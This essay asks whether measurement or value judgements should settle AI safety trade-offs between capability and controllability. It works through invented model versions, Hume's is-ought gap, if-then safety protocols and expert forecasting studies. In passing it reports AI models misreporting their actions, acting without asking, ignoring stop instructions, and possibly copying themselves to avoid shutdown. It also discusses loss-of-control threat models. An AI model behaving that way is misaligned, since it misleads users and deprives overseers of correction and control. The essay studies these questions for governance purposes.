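# Can Evidence Settle AI Safety Trade-offs, or Must Value Judgements Come First?

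## The question, and an example with numbers

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model completed hard tasks better than its predecessors, but Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reported that it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without asking the user. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

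Developers of advanced AI and the governments that regulate them regularly face choices like this one. They have to decide how much capability to give up to keep a system under control, and how sure they must be that it is safe before anyone releases it. Some people expect better measurement to settle such choices. Others reply that no measurement can settle them until somebody has judged what matters and how much. Philosophers have argued over the general form of this disagreement for nearly three centuries, and much of what they worked out applies to AI.

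### Terms

An empirical claim describes how things are or will be, and observation can support or undermine it. "This model ignores one stop instruction in fifty" is an empirical claim, and so is a forecast that the next model will ignore more. A value judgement concerns what is good, what matters, or how much one good is worth relative to another. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, similarly defines a value as the belief that something is desirable or should be the case. The values in dispute here are moral, political and practical. Scientists also value accuracy and internal coherence, but hardly anyone objects to those playing a part in research.

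Practical questions usually mix empirical questions with value judgements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by independent experts, lists as unresolved how likely a model must be to undermine human control before mitigation should be mandatory. It adds that even with agreed thresholds, assessors would find it hard to tell when a model had crossed them. Telling whether a model has crossed a threshold is an empirical problem, but setting the threshold also requires someone to weigh how bad a loss of control would be against how much is worth sacrificing for the mitigation.

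Capability is how well an AI system performs the tasks people give it. Controllability is how reliably people can stop, correct, restrict or oversee it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly describes loss of control as humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

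Controllability differs from alignment, which concerns what a system is trying to do. A system with excellent aims could still be hard to switch off. Controllability is also hard to separate cleanly from capability. Dung describes a system that fails to win a video game, which may be pursuing some other goal or may just not be good enough at the game. He also notes that the training on human feedback that developers use to align models tends to raise their scores on cognitive tests. A model that keeps running after a stop instruction may likewise have misread the instruction, though the failure is the same for the person trying to stop it.

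An evidential standard is how strong the evidence must be before people accept a claim or act on it. It is easy to confuse with the level of safety they demand. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that a 99.9% success rate might count as excellent in most of AI, while in alignment a 0.1% risk of failure could hide a catastrophe. That comparison is about how much failure is tolerable. The evidential standard sets how many tests, and how hostile, it should take before anyone believes the 99.9% figure, and the paper calls for this standard to be strict too.

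A claim isn't refuted just because the evidence for it falls short of a standard. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of existing evaluations, found only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios and attributed this to the immaturity of evaluation science. It explicitly declined to conclude that the risk is low.

### Three versions of a model

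This invented example uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A developer has three versions of one model and will release one. Tests measure the share of tasks each version solves, as a proxy for capability, and how many of 1,000 stop instructions it ignores, as a proxy for controllability.

| Version | Tasks solved | Stop instructions ignored, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20 |
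| B | 84% | 5 |
| C | 80% | 8 |

Real developers run similar tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for an earlier model, has a section on obeying restrictions, part of which covers whether the model respects warnings.

Measurements alone are enough to rule out version C. Version B solves more tasks than C and ignores fewer instructions, so anyone who wants both capability and controllability has no reason to pick C, however they weigh the two. C is a dominated option, meaning that another option is better on at least one count and at least as good on all the others.

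A and B are left. Neither dominates the other, and together they form the frontier, the set of options that no other option dominates. Moving along the frontier gains more of one good only by giving up some of another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a general reason to expect real frontiers to hold more than one option. It argues that a system's "variety", which gives it capability and flexibility, often conflicts with its alignment with whoever is supposed to direct it, so that one cannot maximise both. The argument is conceptual, allows for cases in which more variety helps alignment, and does not estimate how much is lost by making a system safer. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI accepts that tighter restrictions make its GPT-6.2 models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

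Choosing B over A means giving up 6 percentage points of capability to get 15 fewer failures per 1,000, which is 0.4 points for each failure avoided. Whether that is a good bargain depends on the exchange rate, meaning how much of one good a person would give up for a unit of another. Write *w* for the number of points of capability that a person would give up to have one fewer ignored instruction per 1,000. The person's overall score for a version is then the percentage of tasks solved minus *w* times the number of instructions ignored:

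- A scores 90 − 20*w*
- B scores 84 − 5*w*
- C scores 80 − 8*w*

B beats A exactly when 15*w* is greater than 6, or *w* is greater than 0.4. With *w* at 0.2, A scores 86 and B scores 83. With *w* at 1, A falls to 70 and B only to 79. C trails B by 4 + 3*w* points, so it ranks below B at any positive exchange rate.

The 0.4 comes from the data, but each reader has to choose *w*. Repeating the tests could tell the developer more precisely how much B gives up for its extra controllability, but not whether that trade is worth making. Someone who uses the model to tidy spreadsheets, and loses a few seconds when it runs on, might set *w* at 0.1 and choose A. Someone who connects it to the controls of a chemical plant might set *w* at 5 and choose B. Neither has made a mistake in arithmetic, and they can agree on every figure in the table.

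The example simplifies by using a constant *w*, which gives every avoided failure the same value. A person might care much more about avoiding the last five failures than the first five. For that person, the test is whether avoiding all 15 together is worth more than 6 points, and 0.4 is only the average break-even value per failure. The example also leaves out OpenAI's actual choice, which was to release nothing. If releasing nothing counts as solving no tasks and ignoring no instructions, it scores zero, and B beats it only if *w* is below 16.8.

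If each count came from a single run of 1,000 instructions, 5 failures against 8 would be weak evidence of a real difference, because two versions with the same underlying failure rate would differ by three or more about half the time. Even ruling out C therefore requires a standard for how much evidence is enough. For now, this example treats the figures as the true long-run rates.

Removing C also relied on a less visible assumption, that more capability is good. Someone who thinks capability itself is dangerous would disagree, and OpenAI's own rules treat some capabilities as hazards. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), once a model reaches the "Critical" level of skill at cyberattack, the rules call for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)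 makes a more general point with its "capability-control gap", which it defines as the capabilities of AI systems minus the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, constrain and interrupt them. By that definition, the gap widens when capability grows more than control does. The paper adds that a widening gap does not by itself establish inadequate control or catastrophe.

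If less capability is better, C does better than B on capability but worse on following instructions, because it ignores three more. Neither dominates the other any longer. A has the most capability and the most failures, so B and C both dominate it. The frontier is now B and C instead of A and B, though the measurements are the same. Most buyers of software would find the assumption that capability is good too obvious to mention, and for most software they'd be right. But it is still a value judgement that did not come from the tests.

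### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals would state what is the case and then, without explanation, start stating what ought to be. The philosopher Charles Pigden explains in *Hume on Is and Ought* that the conclusion of a logically valid argument cannot contain what the premises do not, so an argument with "ought" in its conclusion but not in its premises is invalid.

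Applied to the example, a valid argument for releasing B would have to run something like this:

1. Compared with A, version B ignores 15 fewer stop instructions per 1,000 and solves 6 points fewer tasks.
2. One fewer ignored instruction per 1,000 is worth more than 0.4 points of capability.
3. Nothing else that matters separates A from B, and the developer ought to release the better of the two.
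4. Therefore the developer ought to release B.

The tests establish line 1. Without lines 2 and 3, nothing follows about what to release.

Pigden concedes that the principle as stated is not quite true, a flaw that the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior pointed out. From "B ignored 5 instructions" it validly follows that either B ignored 5 instructions or the developer ought to release A. The conclusion contains an "ought" that the premise lacks, but this "ought" is vacuous, meaning that any other words could replace it and the inference would still be valid. Pigden's repaired version is that a valid conclusion contains nothing non-vacuous that was not in the premises, which is enough for the present purpose.

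The gap is narrower than people often assume, because it concerns only logic, and a conclusion can sometimes follow from definitions when it doesn't follow from logic alone. Pigden's example is "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife", which holds because of what "bachelor" means. Similarly, if a developer defines "safe" as ignoring fewer than 10 stop instructions per 1,000, B's safety follows from its count. People can still argue about whether that definition captures what they should care about, but they are then no longer arguing about B's count.

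The gap doesn't make values a matter of taste either. Pigden argues that the general rule about valid inference already explains the gap, so it gives no support to the theory, held by some philosophers, that moral words must do something other than state truths. Premises that never mention copper yield no substantial conclusions about copper, and nobody infers from this that copper is a matter of opinion. Hume's point allows that *w* may have a correct value and that people may be able to reason their way towards it, though they won't find it in the table.

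### What "first" can mean

People who hold that values come first may mean that the conclusion needs a value judgement as a premise. This follows from the gap and is very hard to deny. But it doesn't determine when the judgement must be made, so the developer can run every test before thinking about *w*.

They may instead mean that value judgements should be made before measuring. This is clearly right up to a point, since somebody chose to count ignored stop instructions instead of spelling mistakes, presumably because they thought stop instructions mattered more. Fixing *w* in advance is a stronger demand. The best reason for it is that a developer who sees the results first can pick whichever *w* favours the version it already wanted to sell. But measuring first shows how precise the value judgement has to be. To choose between A and B, the developer only needs to know whether its exchange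 rate is above or below 0.4. If B had solved 91% of tasks, it would have dominated A, and anyone who wanted both goods could have chosen B without settling on an exchange rate.

Or they may mean that evidence must not overturn value judgements. This looks wrong as a general rule, at least for judgements like *w*. Suppose investigators found that in nearly all of A's 20 failures the model had merely finished its sentence before stopping. A sensible person would then lower *w*, but only because they also hold a more basic judgement, that serious harm matters a great deal and a second's delay hardly at all. People also dispute whether evidence can change judgements that basic. But a person can accept that every decision needs a value premise and still be willing to revise any particular exchange rate.

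There are three competing positions on how to make decisions like the developer's. One is that evidence should come first, because most disputes about AI safety depend on facts nobody has yet established, and better measurement would settle many of these disputes and narrow the rest. Another is that value judgements should come first, because measurements cannot show which option is better until somebody has judged what matters and how much. The third is that scientists should report which version is best at each exchange rate, and accountable decision-makers should choose the rate.

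## The case that evidence should lead

Almost everyone wants AI systems to be useful and to avoid causing disasters. If two people share both aims and still disagree about releasing a model, they probably expect different things to happen. People who want evidence to lead start from this observation, which comes from an older argument about economics.

Milton Friedman, in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953, reprinted 1966), separated positive economics, which deals with what is, from normative economics, which deals with what ought to be. He suggested that disagreements over economic policy among "disinterested citizens", at least in the Western world of his day, came mostly from different predictions and much less from different basic values, over which he thought people could "ultimately only fight". His example was the minimum wage. Supporters and opponents both wanted workers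 to earn a living wage, but supporters predicted that a legal minimum would raise low pay without eliminating many jobs, while opponents predicted that it would put enough people out of work to make poverty worse. Economists could in principle find out who was right.

He wrote that two people can agree about what a law will do and still disagree about whether that is desirable. But he claimed that most actual disagreement over policy is about predictions, and he acknowledged that this claim was itself empirical and could be refuted. Even if it held for minimum wages in 1953, it might not hold for AI.

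The choice between versions A and B shows how the claim might hold for AI. That choice depended on whether a person's exchange rate, *w*, was above or below 0.4, and *w* usually depends partly on a prediction. Let *h* be the share of ignored instructions that lead to serious harm, and *v* the number of points a person would give up to prevent one serious harm per 1,000 instructions. Then *w* = *h* × *v*. Suppose two people both set *v* at 20. One expects 1% of ignored instructions to cause serious harm, so her *w* is 0.2 and she chooses A. The other expects 5%, so his *w* is 1 and he chooses B. They have the same values, so a good study of what happens after a model ignores an instruction could settle their disagreement. But even if everyone agreed that *h* was 2%, people with *v* above 20 would still choose B and people with *v* below 20 would still choose A.

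Arguing about values early can also waste effort. Suppose the developer's board would need four weeks to agree on an exchange rate, and there is a one-in-four chance that tests will turn up a version that beats all the others on both counts. A board that argues first always spends four weeks on the argument, while a board that tests first spends three on average, because it has to argue only if no such version turns up. But three times in four, the board that tests first will have a finished model and four weeks of argument still ahead, perhaps while competitors release theirs. If delay at that point would be damaging, or if pressure to release would distort the argument, it may be better to argue first and risk wasting some meetings.

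Evidence also matters because the people arguing may have a stake in the outcome. A company can choose whatever exchange rate between safety and other goods suits its product, and nobody can prove it wrong. But if it says its model ignores 5 stop instructions in 1,000, outsiders with access to the model can rerun the test. Friedman remarked that the self-proclaimed experts on economic policy could hardly all be disinterested. The problem is sharper in AI because the people who know most about a new model usually work for the company that wants to sell it. Evidence limits what they can claim only if someone else can check it.

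### A programme for producing evidence

In July 2025 the journal *Science* published a detailed programme of this kind by Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, and 19 co-authors. They asked how evidence should inform AI policy, what the current state of the evidence is, and how policy can help produce more evidence faster. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said the last question was key, because a lack of evidence need not stop governments from acting if they can generate it.

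The co-authors admitted that people have to decide what counts as credible evidence before it can inform policy. Health policy relies on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also accepts theoretical forecasts. AI policy has no settled convention. The co-authors recommended concentrating on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible. In an invented example, if 3 in 100 amateurs could complete a dangerous procedure with a search engine and 5 in 100 with a chatbot, the marginal risk would be 2 in 100. A rule that dealt only with the chatbot could prevent at most those 2. Marginal risk is therefore a good guide to what a rule can achieve, but somebody still has to decide whether preventing 2 in 100 justifies the rule.

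They drew on a forerunner of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the state of the evidence. It listed scams, faked intimate images, unreliability, bias and breaches of privacy as harms already occurring. It found only partial evidence for large effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control, and experts' predictions about these differed widely. The co-authors took that disagreement as a reason to collect more evidence. The assessment of AI-enabled hacking soon became outdated. By October 2026, the economist Tim Harford had mentioned in passing, in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), an AI-powered hack of the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

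Most of their proposals would give outsiders more information about AI risks. Governments should encourage developers to test models before release and to bring in external testers. Those testers should disclose who paid them, how long they had and whether they were free to publish bad results. Developers should tell the public, as well as governments, how they reduce risk. After release, somebody should collect reports of harm, as the American cybersecurity agency does for cyber incidents. Independent researchers need legal protection, because testing a safeguard often means trying to break it, which many companies' terms of service forbid. The co-authors also wanted governments to favour defences already supported by good evidence, such as making ordinary software harder to attack, which helps whether or not the attacker uses AI.

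Proponents of evidence-led policy have recognised that interested parties can exploit evidence. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to delay regulation, and demands for more evidence can delay action on AI too.

### Agreeing on a response before the facts are in

The proposal that bears most directly on disagreement is the if-then protocol, a rule that fixes in advance what people will do if a certain kind of evidence appears. Bommasani and his co-authors noted that fiscal, climate and disaster policy already use such rules. According to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, the general form for AI is that if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place. Its example, from the AI policy writer Holden Karnofsky, is a model that could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. Under the rule, the developer may deploy such a model only if determined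 attackers would reliably fail to get that advice out of it, and must store it so that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

This approach is attractive because people can accept the same rule for different reasons. Suppose one official thinks there is a 5% chance that any model will reach the trigger by 2030, and another thinks the chance is 80%. The first expects the rule to impose almost no burden, while the second expects it to be needed. Both can sign today and let the tests show who was right, which is why Transformer calls the approach "worldview-agnostic".

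That description is fair for the question of whether a dangerous capability will appear, but the two officials still have to write the rule. Say they agree that a developer must not connect a model to industrial machinery if it ignores too many stop instructions. If the trigger is more than 10 ignored instructions per 1,000, the rule stops version A and lets B and C through. If it is more than 6, the rule also stops C, and if it is more than 25, the rule stops none of them, though the test results are the same in each case. The officials must also choose between responses such as a ban, a delay or a warning to buyers, each of which strikes a different balance between losing the use of the model and risking injuries. Their predictions still matter, because an official who expects capabilities to jump suddenly between tests will want a lower trigger to leave some margin.

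Somebody also needs the authority to choose. Transformer reports that some people would leave these commitments to companies, others would have governments force companies to make and keep them, and others would have governments write the commitments themselves. It favours the second option, arguing that nobody yet knows enough about which capabilities are dangerous to fix particular rules in law. That is a reasonable view of the state of knowledge, and acting on it would leave companies choosing the triggers.

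Bommasani and his co-authors describe extensive debate as "both healthy and necessary for democratically legitimate policy-making", and ask that it rest on the available evidence. They call agreement on an evidence-based approach only a first step towards resolving the tensions in AI policy. In the best version of the case for letting evidence lead, value judgements still have a place, but evidence should come early and be the main way to narrow disagreement.

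### Does evidence bring people together?

Researchers can test whether evidence narrows disagreement. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, describes a project that brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. They disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The 11 sceptics were two specialists and nine superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in the effective altruism movement had suggested them.

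The participants read, forecast and argued online and by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Over that time, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even some of that change came from events outside the study, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed it to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in a peer-reviewed journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

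The institute also asked what evidence might narrow the disagreement more than discussion had. It asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100 and would mostly be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. People who want evidence to lead would commission just this sort of test of controllability. The institute calculated that the answer would shrink the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

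Even a 5% reduction in the expected gap is compatible with large changes of mind. The institute describes a concerned person who starts at 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her forecast will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her forecast will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is the 25% she started with. If she had expected the evidence to lower her forecast on average, she should have lowered it already. The two groups also tended to pick different cruxes. Concerned participants cared most about progress in aligning AI, and sceptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power, so an answer that changed one group's forecasts might not change the other's.

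Disagreements about the longer term explained most of the gap. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic, 88% for the median concerned participant). They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop goals that threatened people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. These answers reflected different habits of thought. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

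This is evidence about 22 people whom the institute picked because they disagreed. It is also mainly evidence about discussion, because eight weeks is a short time to learn anything new about AI and most of the questions the participants chose haven't resolved yet. Partial convergence is common when scientific opponents work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had done so, about 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives more reason for hope. It found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Information might change their minds, although it is equally plausible that people who already worry about catastrophe are more likely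 to read about it.

Results from 2026 give somewhat more support to the view that evidence brings agreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists repeated a forecast from nine months earlier of how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. Among those who answered both times, experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17. There was plenty of news about AI in those months, which may well have caused the change. But 74% of the panellists moved by less than a point, and members of the public hardly moved, so the gap between the public and the experts grew. The forecast was also about the size of AI's effects, which people can agree on while disagreeing about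 the danger.

The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) found that experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar estimates of the danger. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's median was 35%. However, medians can hide disagreement within a group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the same panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

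Results should eventually show which forecasters are more accurate, but they haven't yet. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that specialists and superforecasters made in 2022 on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate. Forecasts of extinction are hard to score anyway because, as Harford points out, nobody could check them afterwards. He describes a newer project, whose members include the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, that has AI systems forecast smaller losses of money and life as well as enormous ones. People can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones.

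AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of AI catastrophe have no validated method behind them and may be only guesses. If so, the gap between forecasts of 0.12% and 20% may persist for a long time, however many tests people run. The essay adds that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. No forecast could confirm this principle, because it concerns the proper use of power.

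### What the lasting disagreement is about

Friedman's claim needs more than lasting disagreement. It needs the disagreement to be over predictions. The closest test for AI comes from Koçak, Puranam and Truong, in *Why They Disagree* (2025), who revised their study in September 2026. They used several language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an American interview series, and to pair optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones. For each pair that conflicted, the models looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others, and sorted them by type. The averages for two of the debates were:

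| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |

The few remaining disagreements were about definitions. One pair was Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently. Their dispute fits the pattern Friedman described, since they agreed that human extinction would be unacceptable but disagreed about how gradually capability would arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

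The case for letting evidence lead doesn't hold for every debate about AI. In the debate over whether AI companions are good for people, about a third of the disagreements were about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who argued for companions, cited measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measurements, but he doubted that relief provided by an artificial companion was what people should seek.

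Even for existential risk, the result probably understates the role of values. LeCun concluded that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy that permanent control is impossible. Both are claims about what is or will be true, so an argument between them will naturally be about mechanisms and forecasts. Neither man had to say how much capability he would give up to reduce the risk by a given amount. When the comparison did involve what to do, as with OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio on whether job losses call for urgent action, two of the four root disagreements were about values. Koçak and colleagues respond to the related worry that speakers leave their values unstated. They note that their method infers unstated premises and that the adversarial collaboration also found little moral conflict. But the collaboration asked its participants for forecasts, and people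 can forecast a catastrophe without revealing what they would sacrifice to prevent it.

A lasting factual disagreement doesn't always matter to the decision, either. Suppose a government would impose a costly restriction if the chance of catastrophe were above some threshold. If the threshold were 0.1%, the final medians of both groups in the adversarial collaboration would justify the restriction, and if it were 30%, neither would. The disagreement affects the choice only if the threshold lies between 0.12% and 20%. One sceptic made a similar point, writing that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should bring the same policy response as a 25% chance. That participant judged the stakes to be so high that the disputed range of probabilities made no practical difference.

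People can easily add such a judgement without noticing. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if no new safeguards were added. The study presents 10% as a convenient level for comparison, not an objective threshold. In the study's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), co-author Neil Thompson said that risks at that level would be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. Perhaps AI should meet those industries' standards, but the experts' estimates can't establish that it should, because someone could accept every estimate and still reject the comparison.

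Two sides may argue only about forecasts and still hold different values. Friedman warned that both experts and laymen are tempted to bend their findings to fit what they already want. The Forecasting Research Institute raised a similar possibility about its own participants, and found that one of the best predictors of whether they would change their minds was whether their peers did. Koçak and colleagues worry that disagreements that are now mostly about forecasts could become conflicts of identity.

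Even if the forecasts did converge, people who accepted them could still disagree about whether to develop AI quickly. The institute's median expert puts the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 at 10% if AI progresses rapidly and 2% if it progresses slowly. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from the same panel, lists a ten-year increase in life expectancy among the possible benefits of rapid progress.

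## The case that value judgements come first

Someone who accepts the experts' forecasts about rapid progress in AI still has to decide whether ten more years of life are worth the extra risk of mass death.

People who put value judgements first think many serious choices about AI safety look like this. Their three arguments, about logic, about what to measure and about exchange rates, support rather different conclusions.

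### The missing premise

Suppose version B is more controllable than version A but less capable. Because of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", these facts alone don't show that the developer should choose B. That conclusion also requires a judgement that B's extra controllability is worth more than the capability it lacks. Someone who accepted the same facts but made the opposite judgement could recommend A.

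The developer might try to fill the gap with another fact. "B will cause fewer accidents" supports choosing B only if avoiding those accidents matters more than finishing the extra tasks. "Nine in ten customers prefer B" supports it only if the developer should give customers what they prefer, which people living next to a customer's chemical plant might dispute. A new fact can make the missing premise so easy to accept that stating it would be pedantic, but the conclusion still depends on it.

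A decision can depend on a value premise without people having to debate that premise first. Deciding to carry an umbrella, for example, depends on the premise that getting wet is bad, but people don't need to discuss that before checking the forecast.

### Deciding what to count

The argument about measurement gives a better reason to start with values. Ralph Keeney (1992), in *Value-focused thinking*, argued that people should begin a decision with the objectives it is meant to serve. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he complains that people usually list their options before asking how to judge them. He considers this backward, because options matter only as means to what people value, and recommends "values first".

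His example is air pollution. People who drew up pollution standards usually looked at the concentration of each pollutant in parts per million. If they had asked the people affected what they cared about, they would have heard about health, visibility and jobs. Concentrations may be a fair guide to health, but they don't measure effects on jobs.

A count of ignored stop instructions could mislead in the same way. Suppose investigators sort the failures in the invented example by what the model was doing at the time. Of A's 20 failures per 1,000 instructions, 19 happened while it was editing documents and delayed the user by a few seconds. One happened while it was running machinery that could have injured someone. Of B's 5 failures, 3 involved such machinery. Anyone who cares only about the dangerous failures should now compare 1 with 3. A also solves more tasks, so they can choose A, which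 had looked less controllable, without deciding how many solved tasks are worth one failure. Repeating the original count would not have revealed this, because it did not separate dangerous failures from minor ones.

Somebody must also decide whose losses to count. The people who buy a more capable model get most of its benefits, but the model may injure a worker who had no say in the purchase. A developer that records only harm to customers will leave that worker out of its figures, however carefully it collects them.

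Keeney thinks the greatest benefit of starting with values is that people come up with better options. If the developer asks why anyone wants a model to obey stop instructions, the answer may be that people want whatever the model is running to stop. An engineer could then add a separate switch that halts the work without waiting for the model to obey. Suppose version A with this switch solves 89% of tasks and fails to stop twice in 1,000 attempts. It beats B on both measures, and a team that spent its time choosing between A and B might never have built it.

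Keeney also accepts that going back and forth between values and options is useful. That matters here because the developer might not have thought to separate document editing from machinery until somebody read through the failures. His argument gives good reason to ask what matters, and to whom, before measuring anything, but little reason to refuse to add to the list of values afterwards.

### What more data can narrow

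Even when everyone agrees on what to count, more measurements of A and B give a more precise estimate of the break-even rate (6 points divided by 15 failures, or 0.4 points per failure), but not of anyone's exchange rate, *w*.

If the developer gives each version 1,000 instructions and sees 20 failures in one and 5 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference is about 5 to 25 failures per 1,000. If the 6-point gap is treated as exact, the break-even rate is between 0.24 and 1.1. With a million instructions each and the same failure rates, the interval for the difference narrows to between 14.7 and 15.3 per 1,000, and the break-even rate to between 0.39 and 0.41.

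Economists can estimate people's exchange rates from what they pay. Suppose buyers will pay $10,000 a year for one more point of capability and $1,000 a year for one fewer ignored instruction per 1,000. Their *w* is then 0.1, which favours version A. This is an empirical finding, but only about the buyers. The neighbours of a chemical plant, who might set *w* at 5, aren't buying anything, so these payments don't reflect their preferences. Research could in principle reveal every exchange rate in a dispute, but the developer would still have to decide whose to use.

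### When nobody needs to agree on a rate

The argument about exchange rates goes too far if it implies that people must agree on *w* before they can choose, since all that matters is which side of the break-even rate they are on. Sensitivity analysis shows when a disagreement about *w* makes a difference, by changing an uncertain input and checking whether the best option changes. Here are four invented buyers with very different rates:

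| Buyer | *w* | Score for A | Score for B | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 0.1 | 88 | 83.5 | A, by 4.5 |
| Warehouse | 0.6 | 78 | 81 | B, by 3 |
| Hospital | 2 | 50 | 74 | B, by 24 |
| Chemical plant | 5 | −10 | 59 | B, by 69 |

If the warehouse, the hospital and the plant are the only ones choosing, they can agree on B without arguing about the correct rate, even though the plant's rate is more than eight times the warehouse's. They need to have that argument only if the office joins in.

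The same analysis shows when more testing is worthwhile. After 1,000 instructions each, the break-even rate could lie anywhere between 0.24 and 1.1. The hospital and the plant are above that range and the office is below it, so none of them needs better data. The warehouse, at 0.6, could be above or below the break-even rate, and the million-instruction test would settle its choice.

But agreement of this kind depends on who takes part. A developer that consulted only offices would find everyone in favour of A.

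Any attempt to settle the dispute by comparing what the office and the plant would lose from getting the wrong version takes a further value judgement, because the result depends on the unit. In points of capability, the plant would lose 69 and the office only 4.5. Converted into ignored instructions at each buyer's own rate, the plant's loss is equivalent to 13.8 extra ignored instructions per 1,000 (69 divided by 5) and the office's to 45 (4.5 divided by 0.1), so the office appears to lose more. The tests give no reason to prefer one unit to the other.

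### Controllability as a constraint

Some people would refuse to name any value of *w* because they think no gain in capability can make up for a system not being controllable enough. They might set a limit of 10 ignored instructions per 1,000 and consider capability only among the versions that meet it. Version A fails, B and C pass, and the developer picks B because it is the more capable of the two. A would still fail if it solved every task, whereas the warehouse would switch to A once A solved more than 93%.

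A more extreme rule would always favour the more controllable option and use capability only to break ties. Few people would accept this rule, because it would rank a version that solved 10% of tasks and ignored 4 instructions above B, and would rank releasing nothing above both.

A limit avoids this, but somebody has to choose it. Someone may pick 10 instead of 1 because a limit of 1 would rule out every useful model, which looks like trading capability against controllability after all. One reply is that the trade happens once, when people write the rule, and not every time a developer under commercial pressure has a promising model. Another is that people exposed to a risk have a right not to bear more than a certain amount of it, however much others gain. Most people think a surgeon may not take a kidney from an unwilling patient to save somebody else, and they don't reach that view by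 working out an exchange rate.

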